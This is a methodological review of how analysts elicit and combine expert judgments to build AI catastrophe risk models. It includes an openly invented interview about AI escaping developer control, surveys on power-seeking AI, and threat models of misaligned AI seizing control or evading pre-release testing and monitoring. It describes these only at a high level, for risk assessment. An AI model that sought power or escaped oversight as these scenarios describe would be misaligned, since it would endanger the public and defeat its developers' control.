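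Experts often talk about evidence as if it were a cause. In Nadkarni and Shenoy's example, a buyer sees a dent and concludes that the car has been in an accident, but the accident caused the dent. An AI expert might similarly say that if a company stops publishing its safety results, it has probably stopped doing the tests. In the model, the arrow should run from the decision about testing to the lack of published results. If the analyst draws it in the order the expert spoke, the model will imply that forcing companies to publish would make them test, which may be true but isn't what the expert claimed.

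An expert may believe that accidents lead to regulation and that regulation prevents accidents, but a Bayesian network cannot contain a loop like this. Nadkarni and Shenoy solve the problem by splitting an event by date, so that accidents before 2030 affect regulation, which affects accidents after 2030. Wilkerson and Smith, who had the same problem with poverty and illness, also consider leaving out one of the links, or using a line without an arrowhead where the direction is unclear. Splitting events by date looks like the best choice for AI risk, because how much regulation helps may depend on whether it comes before or after the first serious accident.

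Wilkerson and Smith also warn that groups of experts tend to discuss what they can measure and neglect the underlying forces. In AI, experts might discuss test scores but never the reasons companies release systems. Stories about particular incidents can bring out these forces, but the interviewer then has to steer the expert back to the general pattern.

For a more thorough check, the interviewer can ask whether each event influences each of the others. Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues (2016), in *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment*, developed an online version and tried it on tuberculosis. Five events require 20 questions. Sorting the events by time removes the questions about whether a later event influences an earlier one, which leaves 12 in their example. Ten unsorted events would require 90, so this check works better as a questionnaire after the interview, or with a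 very small diagram.

Analysts cannot easily tell how well any of these techniques capture what an expert thinks. They can score a forecaster by comparing the forecasts with what happened, but Nane asks how to measure performance when the product is a diagram. For now, the main test is whether experts recognise their own thinking in the diagram and accept what follows from it.

### An invented interview

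The expert, answers and numbers in the following example are invented. The expert has spent several years testing AI systems before release, and initially estimates a 5% chance of a disaster before 2035 in which an AI system escapes its developer's control and more than a thousand people die.

The interviewer asks how such a disaster could come about. "Somebody releases a system that nobody has tested properly," the expert says, adding that when two companies are a few weeks apart, they cut back on testing. The interviewer then asks how the disaster could happen even if the company had finished its tests. The expert says someone might steal the system and remove its safeguards, but considers this less likely.

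The interviewer takes three events from these answers and turns each into a yes-or-no question. Are the two leading companies in a close race in 2030, meaning less than three months apart? Does one of them release a major system that year without finishing its planned tests? Does the disaster happen? The first diagram has an arrow from the race to the cut in testing and another from the cut in testing to the disaster. Theft has no box of its own, so the chance of disaster when testing is complete includes the risk from theft.

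The expert thinks a close race is 60% likely. In a race, there is a 70% chance that a company will cut its testing short, compared with 20% otherwise. The chance of disaster is 10% if testing is cut short and 2% if it isn't. The overall chance that testing is cut short is therefore 50% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2), and the chance of disaster is 6% (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02). That is close to the opening estimate of 5%, and the expert is happy with the new figure.

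The interviewer then describes the diagram in plain words and asks about a missing arrow, from the race to the disaster. If the expert knew that a company had finished every test, would it still matter whether there was a race? The expert hasn't considered this, but says that it would, because tests miss things and a company in a close race would be slow to withdraw a system that showed signs of trouble. The race now has arrows to both of the other events, so the expert has to give four probabilities of disaster instead of two.

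| Close race? | Testing cut short? | Chance of this combination | Chance of disaster, first version | Chance of disaster, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 42% | 10% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Yes | No | 18% | 2% | 4% |
| No | No | 32% | 2% | 1% |

To get the total chance of disaster, we multiply the chance of disaster in each combination by the chance of that combination, then add the results. The total is 6.0% for the first version and 6.1% for the revised one, so an analyst who needed only the total could have skipped the extra question. But suppose that a government can either force companies to finish their tests or prevent the race, and that the arrows represent real causes.

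| | First version | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Companies always finish their tests | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| There is no close race | 3.6% | 1.8% |

The revision changes which policy is better. In the first version, the race does harm only by cutting testing short, so a testing rule removes all of that harm. In the revised version, the race also makes companies reluctant to withdraw a dangerous system, which a testing rule doesn't fix. Preventing the race addresses that reluctance and also makes cuts in testing less common.

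The interviewer should also take this result back to the expert, because it depends on some small numbers. Preventing the race stays ahead if any one of the four revised chances of disaster changes by a percentage point, but lowering the 4% to 2% would put the testing rule ahead again, so that figure is worth asking about a second time. Nicholson and colleagues suggest a broader check, in which experts predict the outcomes of scenarios that include common, extreme and rare ones, and the analyst compares their predictions with the model's.

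*Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks* recommends collecting the numbers in random order and showing experts how they fit together only after collecting them all. Otherwise an expert who wants to end up at 5% can adjust each answer to get there, and the agreement between the diagram and the opening estimate would be worthless as a check.

### Keeping rival diagrams apart

Another expert may connect the same events differently. Nicholson and colleagues combine such diagrams by a vote on each arrow, which gains a point for every expert who would include it and loses a point for every expert who would not. The modeller can then refine the result by hand. This may work well for tuberculosis, where the experts all study the same known disease, but for AI risk it could easily produce a diagram that none of the experts believes.

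Suppose three experts are discussing a race between companies, serious accidents and regulation. One thinks the race causes accidents, which lead to regulation. Another thinks accidents lead to regulation, which slows the race. The third thinks regulation slows the race and the race causes accidents. Two of the three experts support each causal link, so a diagram that combines their views by majority forms a circle. None of the experts described a circle, and a Bayesian network cannot contain one. The modeller could break the circle by fixing the order of the events, but that would impose an answer to one of the questions the experts disagree about.

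*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, points out that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought. It suggests analysts may do better to examine the effect of each judgment separately than to combine them. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) also says that combining judgments makes sense only in some cases.

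To keep the diagrams separate, the analyst needs one definition of the outcome for everyone and a separate record for each expert. Each record contains the expert's diagram, the expert's own numbers and the words that led to each arrow. Some differences between diagrams will only be differences in vocabulary. If one expert talks about "competition" and another about "race dynamics", the analyst can use one label once both agree that they mean the same event. A pile sort could help by showing how each expert uses the terms. When the experts really disagree, the analyst can show each of them the arrows that others drew and ask what would persuade them to add or remove one.

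An analyst will only get competing diagrams by interviewing people who are likely to disagree. McCaslin and colleagues looked for people with different views on how soon advanced AI would arrive and how high the risk was. Of their 21 experts, 13 still put the risk of extinction above 10%, so the team chose three superforecasters with lower estimates to balance the sample.

The analyst then calculates the total risk and the effect of each policy under every diagram. Suppose the two versions in the invented interview had come from two different experts. Their estimates of the total risk, 6.0% and 6.1%, would suggest that they agree, even though the testing rule reduces risk more in one expert's model and preventing the race reduces it more in the other's. Averaging their results would give a risk of 2.4% with the testing rule and 2.7% without a race, which makes the policies look almost equally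 effective when each expert's model shows a clear difference between them. A decision-maker may still want one combined figure, but by comparing the diagrams the analyst can see that the experts disagree about whether a company in a close race would withdraw a dangerous system, and can ask people who have had to make such decisions.

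## What have interviews about AI risk found that cheaper sources missed?

Several groups have interviewed experts about AI risk since 2022, and most only published what the experts told them. McCaslin and colleagues also tried to measure whether their interviews produced anything better than what was already available for free. They turned the events their 24 interviewees named into 75 forecasting questions, then compared some of these with popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

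### How to score a question

The comparison needs a measure of how informative a question is, meaning how much someone expects its answer to reduce their uncertainty about the final outcome. The measure has to combine how much an event would change the person's estimate with how likely the event is. A question about an event that would greatly change the estimate is still a poor one if the event almost certainly won't happen.

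Suppose an expert gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, and thinks a certain event is 20% likely and would raise that estimate to 30%. The two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%, so the estimate must fall to 5% if the event doesn't happen (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%).

McCaslin and colleagues measure uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory. For an outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is

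H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is zero for someone who is certain and reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%.

| | Chance | Estimate of catastrophe | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 10% | 0.469 |
| The event happens | 20% | 30% | 0.881 |
| The event doesn't happen | 80% | 5% | 0.286 |

The expected uncertainty after the answer is 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.405 bits. That is 0.064 bits, or about 14%, below the original 0.469, so the question scores 14%. A question that settled the matter would score 100%. If the event happens, the expert becomes less certain, because 30% is closer to 50% than 10% is. The score is still positive because the event not happening is much more likely and makes the expert more certain.

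Dividing by the starting uncertainty makes scores comparable between people whose initial estimates of extinction risk differ widely. Without it, someone who thinks extinction almost impossible would give every question a tiny score, because they have so little uncertainty to reduce.

### What the raters thought of the questions

Eight superforecasters did most of the rating. On average, they gave AI a 0.25% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. They rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 from the forecasting sites, and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts concerned about AI, whose average estimate was 17%, rated smaller random selections, so each question they saw has only four to six expert ratings. The table gives the average scores for ten questions.

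| Question | Source | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, housing or the internet | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
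| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it has sought power | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, specialists think an extinction-level pathogen is possible and will be fairly cheap to make | Interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment still looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | Interviews | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
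| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Sites | 0.28% | Not asked |
| An AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet before 2030 | Sites | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | Sites | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative on average as those from the sites (p = .025, so a gap this large would appear about one time in forty if there were no real difference). Among questions with later dates, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but the gap was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten from the sites.

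Even so, the superforecasters expected the best question to remove only about 6% of their uncertainty, and most of the others to remove less than 2%.

### How much of the ninefold gap is due to the interviews?

A single superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% in the table's second row. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That gives a score of 25% by the formula above, so the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without this answer, the ninefold gap would be roughly sixfold. One strong opinion also explains the high average on the question about a million deaths. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. That is reasonable, but it makes the size of the gap very uncertain.

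The team had also filtered the interview questions. Most of the 13 had done well in a quick first round, when the same superforecasters spent about a minute on each question and five colleagues stood in for the experts. The questions from the sites had not been screened this way, because the team chose them mainly for their number of users. The ninefold figure therefore compares some of the better interview questions with popular questions, and is weak evidence about the average of all 75.

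The filter was not very reliable either. Every superforecaster who rated the question about deep-learning revenue in the first round scored it zero, yet it came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. The experts' second favourite for 2030 was about AI systems that buy things without human involvement, and the team had picked it at random from the bottom half as a check. The discarded questions may well include some that experts would have valued.

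Popular questions from forecasting sites are also a weak baseline. People on these sites choose what they enjoy forecasting, and the questions about language models playing chess and about AI-made films scored practically zero. McCaslin and colleagues were trying to write informative questions and the sites' users mostly weren't, so some of the gap may come from that effort rather than from the interviews. The team could have tested this by writing a second set of questions from published reports alone and putting it through the same filter and raters, but they did not. The concerned experts gave their third-highest score to a Metaculus question about machines matching human intelligence, which suggests the gap could be smaller in such a test.

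All the scores also depend on people predicting how they would change their own minds. Those predictions may be wrong, and the first real check will come when the 2030 questions have answers. The raters' views of the future may have changed by then. In 2023 the superforecasters gave the million-death scenario a 6% chance. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters both thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harm by 2050, though "major harm" covers a different set of events from the million-death scenario.

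### Were the ideas new?

The content of the questions shows more clearly what the interviews added. By the team's classification, 20% of the interview questions were about harms from AI, compared with 7% of the much larger set from the sites. For alignment, the figures were 20% and 12%. One team member searched the sites for 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment. Existing questions fully or mostly captured two of the ideas, partly captured 12, and missed most or all of the other 17. The sites had especially few questions about how AI developers regard safety work.

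One idea the forecasting sites had mostly missed was that somebody builds advanced AI that can plan and understands strategy, "as defined by Carlsmith". The expert who raised it was citing the first step of a published model. A forecasting site can lack an idea that is easy to find in a report, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the experts added to the literature.

Combinations of themes look harder to get from reading. Ten of the 25 alignment questions join two themes, usually with "and". Two of those ten join harm from AI to the political response, much like the question about a million deaths, which joins a disaster to a weak response. In a risk model, these would be two connected events, and the chance of a later catastrophe would depend on whether governments learn from an earlier one.

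Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk of extinction under all sixteen combinations of answers to four leading questions. Their average estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. By then the group's average estimate of extinction had risen from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in early 2024, mainly because two people had roughly quadrupled theirs. McCaslin and colleagues can't say whether this was a response to news about AI or to the exercise of thinking through the combinations. If it was the exercise, it changed some people's estimates substantially without introducing any new event.

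### One event, two opposite meanings

Experts and superforecasters both ranked the question about people losing access to money, elections or housing first among the 2030 questions, but they disagreed sharply about some other questions. The clearest case is the question of whether an aligned AGI will exist by 2070. If none did, the experts would on average multiply their estimated probability of extinction by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8.

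McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned AGI as a sign that there might be no AGI at all. The experts presumably pictured a world with an unaligned AGI. A risk model therefore needs to separate whether AGI exists from whether it is aligned. Asking for more precise percentages would not have resolved this difference in how the two groups understood the original question.

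The experts also found the later questions much more informative than those for 2030, with an average score of 5.9% compared with 0.63% (p = .043). They seem to have expected to remain uncertain for decades. With so few raters, the details of these rankings could easily be noise, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried a more intensive way to find out why such groups disagree. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the source of their dispute. Eleven participants were experts concerned about AI and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median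 concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so partly because, since GPT-4 came out, the public and policymakers had been paying more attention to the danger. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap.

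Events before 2030 explained little of the gap either. One of the best cruxes was what the testing group ARC Evals, now called METR, would find about AI systems' ability to act on their own. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The two sides differed more about the longer term. They disagreed about when AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. But when the organisers asked how likely a wider range of terrible outcomes was over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or human well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

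This near-agreement is probably the most useful result for someone building a model. Carlsmith's steps have a single deadline, so a person who expects disaster in 2150 gives the same low answers as someone who never expects one. A model with dates would distinguish these two views. But the organisers changed both the period and the range of outcomes in the same question, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the extra time.

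Some of the disagreement would not fit into any model because it concerned whether to trust a whole diagram. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. An analyst who interviews both groups should record these views separately from the diagram's arrows.

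In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers, instead of conducting their own interviews. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk. As in the adversarial collaboration, optimists and pessimists differed mainly about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

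This is strong evidence that an analyst can list most of the main points of dispute from recordings. Recordings reveal less about how an expert's claims fit together. Across all topics, 76% of the conclusions that Koçak and colleagues extracted depended on at least one unstated premise, and speakers left about a third of their causal claims implicit. The language models had to infer both from the rest of the argument. Each unstated causal claim is an arrow missing from the expert's diagram, and an interviewer could have asked about it.

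### Catastrophe without a takeover

*Big Picture AI Safety* is closer to a search for missing routes to catastrophe than McCaslin and colleagues' study of warning signs or the adversarial collaboration on sources of disagreement. Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR AI, a research nonprofit, and asked each how AI would be most likely to cause an existential catastrophe. In the standard story, an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control because control would help it achieve them. Seven experts accepted this to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. McLean warns against assuming that the rest disagreed, since not every topic came up in every interview.

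Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that language models have turned out to understand what people mean well. Turner thought that if an AI did take over, it would be because a person had told it to. The AI researcher Nora Belrose was more worried about extreme inequality that becomes permanent once most people's labour is worth nothing. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law, described a collapse of trust. In this account, AI systems spread through banking, law and other institutions but do not reliably follow society's rules. People withdraw from those institutions, as depositors do in a bank run, and the economy fails. Recovery is difficult because nobody knows how to rebuild trust.

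Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent inequality at about 5%. In a model with only the takeover route, Belrose's estimate would be 1%, but the chance of at least one of the two outcomes is nearly 6% if they are independent. None of the structural changes that Bates tried on Carlsmith's model had as large an effect. The risk an expert worries about also affects the policies they favour. Belrose favours open-source AI because it gives ordinary people access to the technology, while another interviewee saw the misuse of open-source systems as the main existential threat.

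These routes were not all new. Carlsmith had explicitly excluded cases where AI gives the wrong people too much power, so a careful reader would already know that his model left out permanent inequality. Hadfield's route is a more promising addition, because it requires neither an AI that seeks power nor a person who misuses one. McLean started the project believing that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations, but a modeller would still have to check each idea against the literature.

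Four interviewees thought events would be too complicated for a simple story, and McLean often had to press people for a concrete example. A model drawn from such an interview would have a neater structure than the expert believes in. A broad box for "other routes", with a note on why the expert would not divide it further, may represent their view more faithfully.

### Objections from outside AI safety

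McLean's interviewees all took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed a much less committed group of 97 AI researchers, 92 of them selected from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the standard arguments that AI could be dangerous. They were fairly evenly split on whether the arguments were valid, and only 41% had previously heard of AI alignment.

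Many of their objections described safeguards. Some expected developers to solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work. Others thought that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release, or that people and other AI systems would monitor systems in use. A modeller can represent each safeguard as an event that might block a route to catastrophe, then ask an expert who is worried about AI why the safeguard would fail. Other objections, such as the claim that people have alignment problems too, are harder to place in a diagram.

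Gates also changed some of the opinions the project recorded. Of the 58 researchers Gates asked, 24 said they had changed their minds about something during the interview, and about half of the participants reported five or six months later that it had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The answers are therefore partly reactions to an argument, and may not show how these researchers thought about the risk beforehand.

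Gates published many of the transcripts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews, then reworded the top nine as statements for a survey of 111 AI experts. Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch off a badly behaved AI and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. As with Bates's survey, the answers alone can't show whether the events are connected or people adopt a whole outlook at once, but a follow-up interview could explore this.

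By contrast, everyone interviewed for AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* was already working to reduce AI risk. The interviewers asked for a probability of extinction by 2100, then spent most of the time on which evidence the person found most convincing. They had prepared follow-up questions on misalignment and on whether AI systems would seek power. These interviews could help a modeller judge how well the evidence supports a particular step. They are less likely to reveal a route to catastrophe that the model is missing, because the follow-up topics come from existing arguments. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the interviews as evidence in favour of the claims, not as an unbiased review.

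### What people inside AI companies described

The most useful recent interviews for a modeller are about AI systems that do AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

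In the 1960s, I. J. Good had already described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines, but the interviewees were more specific about how it would connect to other dangers. In 18 of the interviews, they described automated research as amplifying every other AI risk, and in 17 they worried that progress would be too fast for people to understand or regulate. In a causal diagram, automated research would be a common cause of both how soon dangerous systems exist and whether institutions respond in time.

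Interviewees also gave reasons why the public might never see the most capable systems. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for internal use, 17 of 25, presumably from a looser count. The most common reason was that a release would help competitors. Another was that computing power is scarce, so companies have to choose between serving customers and speeding up their own research. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might produce research worth $1 million in salaries. But a startup founder argued that holding back a model is expensive because companies have to show investors growing revenue.

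A risk model needs a separate event for internal use, because outsiders cannot test or restrict a system they don't know about, and a rule that applies only at release comes too late if the danger begins inside a company. Even on this topic, the interviewees mostly gave reasons for a known concern. But insiders tend to know more than readers of published work about how companies divide their computing power between customers and research, and that information could help someone estimate how likely internal use is.

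Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A modeller could represent this distinction by splitting "AI automates AI research" into two events. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation, while the academics more often expected major obstacles, so interviewing only one group would be a mistake.

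Field and colleagues mention two earlier interview studies of the same subject, one with eight researchers and one with five, which focused on bottlenecks and forecasts. On other subjects, researchers have sometimes used interviews without intending to change the structure of their framework. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, took its framework from the literature and used interviews with six people to illustrate it, two for each of three case studies.

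### From opinions to models

None of these projects was designed to revise a published risk model, and most only described opinions. The table shows what each project changed and, separately, what a modeller could use from it.

| Project | What it changed | What a modeller could use |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Possibly two people's estimates of extinction | Linked events, such as a disaster and a weak response |
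| Adversarial collaboration | Estimates, slightly | A reason to put dates in the model |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | Nothing; it describes opinion | Routes through inequality and loss of trust |
| Gates's interviews | Some interviewees' opinions | Safeguards that could block a route |
| Field | Nothing; it describes opinion | Beliefs that tend to go together |
| AI Impacts | Nothing; it describes opinion | Evidence for existing steps |
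| Field and colleagues | Nothing; it describes opinion | Automated research as a common cause, and internal use as a separate event |
| *Expert Assessment* | Nothing; its structure came from the literature | Examples |

An analyst could add Hadfield's account to Carlsmith's six-step model as a separate route to catastrophe without interviewing anyone new. The account already gives an order of events, in which unreliable AI systems spread, people lose trust, and the economy collapses. But it gives no probabilities, so nobody can yet say whether adding it would raise the total risk estimate by a tenth of a percentage point or by five.

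## How are probabilities attached to the structure and combined?

Before an analyst can add Hadfield's collapse of trust to a model, somebody has to estimate the probability of each step. The interview that produced the route is a poor source for these numbers because it records one person's judgment. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* calls it best practice to ask a diverse group, whose members can question each other's reasoning and share what they know. The analyst then needs a procedure for asking the group and a rule for combining the answers. The choice of average alone changed Bates's estimate by a factor of six.

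### From Delphi to IDEA

In the Delphi method, a coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer separately and give their reasons. The coordinator then sends back a summary without names, usually the middle answer, the spread, and the arguments of people far from the middle. Everyone answers again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity keeps senior people from dominating, but experts may still move towards the middle answer just because it is the middle, which makes the group seem to know more than it does.

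The IDEA protocol is a newer version that lets the experts talk to each other and stops after two rounds. Its name comes from its four stages:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the background material and answers alone, with written reasons.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group its answers and asks about the largest differences, some of which turn out to be different readings of the question.
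3. Estimate: each expert answers again in private and is free to change nothing.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second set of answers mathematically.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues in biology, kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, so that peer pressure would not distort individual judgments. The first stage can also improve the structure. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a study of African wildlife, the lead expert presented draft groupings of species at an opening meeting and often changed them in response to the other experts' comments. A similar meeting about an AI risk model would be the last easy opportunity to fix a badly defined step before people start estimating it.

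Under IDEA, experts give four answers for each quantity, in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between their low and high values. The best guess comes third because experts who start with one tend to stay close to it. Experts choose their own range and then rate their confidence in it because they usually make the range too narrow when they have to give a 90% range.

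The analyst has to convert these ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a low of 10%, a high of 40% and a best guess of 20%, with 60% confidence in the range. A simple way to get a 90% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 5% to 50%.

IDEA has done well on questions that were later answered. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that it has helped groups predict which research findings other scientists could replicate. But *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run trials of treatments for rare diseases, warns that nobody can ensure the experts' beliefs are accurate. It recommends checking them against the trial's data afterwards, but a panel on AI catastrophe would have no trial data to check against.

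### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has made one of the most thorough attempts to use IDEA on AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. A companion paper by much the same team, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

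The team defined each scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. With help from four cybersecurity experts, they narrowed hundreds of possible combinations to nine. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 50 groups each making 10 attempts a year, with a 4% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $4 million of damage a year. The chance of success comes from a chain of steps, each conditional on the one before, as in Carlsmith's model.

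The team first estimated these quantities for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using crime statistics and past cases, and had an expert review each model. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer's comments favoured the original value each time. In one case the team had raised 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. The test involved only one reviewer, and the false values were off by 20 to 65 percentage points, so a reviewer could easily miss smaller errors.

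The team next asked the experts how much AI would help the attackers. An estimate for one AI system would soon be out of date, so the team asked about levels of ability instead. They took five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. For each task, the experts imagined an AI system that could reliably solve that task and easier ones but usually failed at anything harder. They then estimated each quantity in the risk model, assuming the attackers had full use of that system. When a company releases a new AI system, an analyst can look up its benchmark score and read off the estimated risk without consulting the experts again.

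SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made estimates for only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Language models playing the part of experts produced the estimates for the other eight. For that one model, each expert had to give 50 estimates per round (ten quantities at five levels of ability), each with a range, a confidence level and written reasons. To keep the number down, the team did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

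A computer simulation then combined the answers. It first turned each answer into a probability distribution. Then, in each of many runs, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculated the total damage. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the panel is.

Using distributions instead of best guesses makes a real difference, because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which may be far from the average. For quantities without a natural upper limit, SaferAI used a distribution with this average:

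average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of attacks is 20, but it could range from 10 to 120, the average is 35. A model that multiplied the best guesses would leave out the possibility of much higher numbers.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected damage above the level without AI. Systems able to solve all the selected tasks would raise it considerably further. In some scenarios AI increased the damage mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

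In the two models where AI lowered the expected damage, part of the apparent fall in risk may have come from the shape of the simulated experts' ranges. The experts thought current AI tools might hinder some attackers more than help them, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. In the example above, narrowing the range from 10–120 to 10–30 lowers the average from 35 to 20, although the most likely value is still 20.

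The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and those disagreements grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently ignoring it. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they should if they take their colleagues seriously. Some clearly did, but for at least one expert the correlation was only 0.08.

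Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Applying the method to an AI takeover would raise further problems, because there is no baseline without AI, no record of past attempts, and no accepted benchmark for most of the steps. The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about average damage, so the method probably understates risks that come mainly from rare extreme events. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately, so most of the work of modelling catastrophic risk remains to be done.

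### Weighting experts by their record

SaferAI's simulation was equally likely to pick any of the nine experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method at Delft University of Technology that instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

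With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. Suppose one expert's results are 2, 8, 9 and 1, while another, whose ranges are too narrow, gets 5, 5, 5 and 5. Cooke's accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the analyst calculates

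2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in each of the four intervals, and pᵢ is the share expected there (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The analyst then compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The first expert scores about 0.83 and the second about 0.00014. A separate score rewards narrow ranges, and the expert's weight is the product of the two. Since experts usually differ much less in the width of their ranges than in accuracy, the overconfident expert here would have almost no influence. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight at all.

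Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, including Cooke, used this method in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They asked 22 ice-sheet scientists how much melting ice would raise sea levels, and weighted their estimates by how well they answered test questions from their field. If the world warms by 5°C, the combined estimate for 2100 was a median rise of 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. For 2°C, the figures were 26 and 81 centimetres. They also asked the scientists how the processes involved depend on one another, because ice losses that tend to rise together make a very high total more likely.

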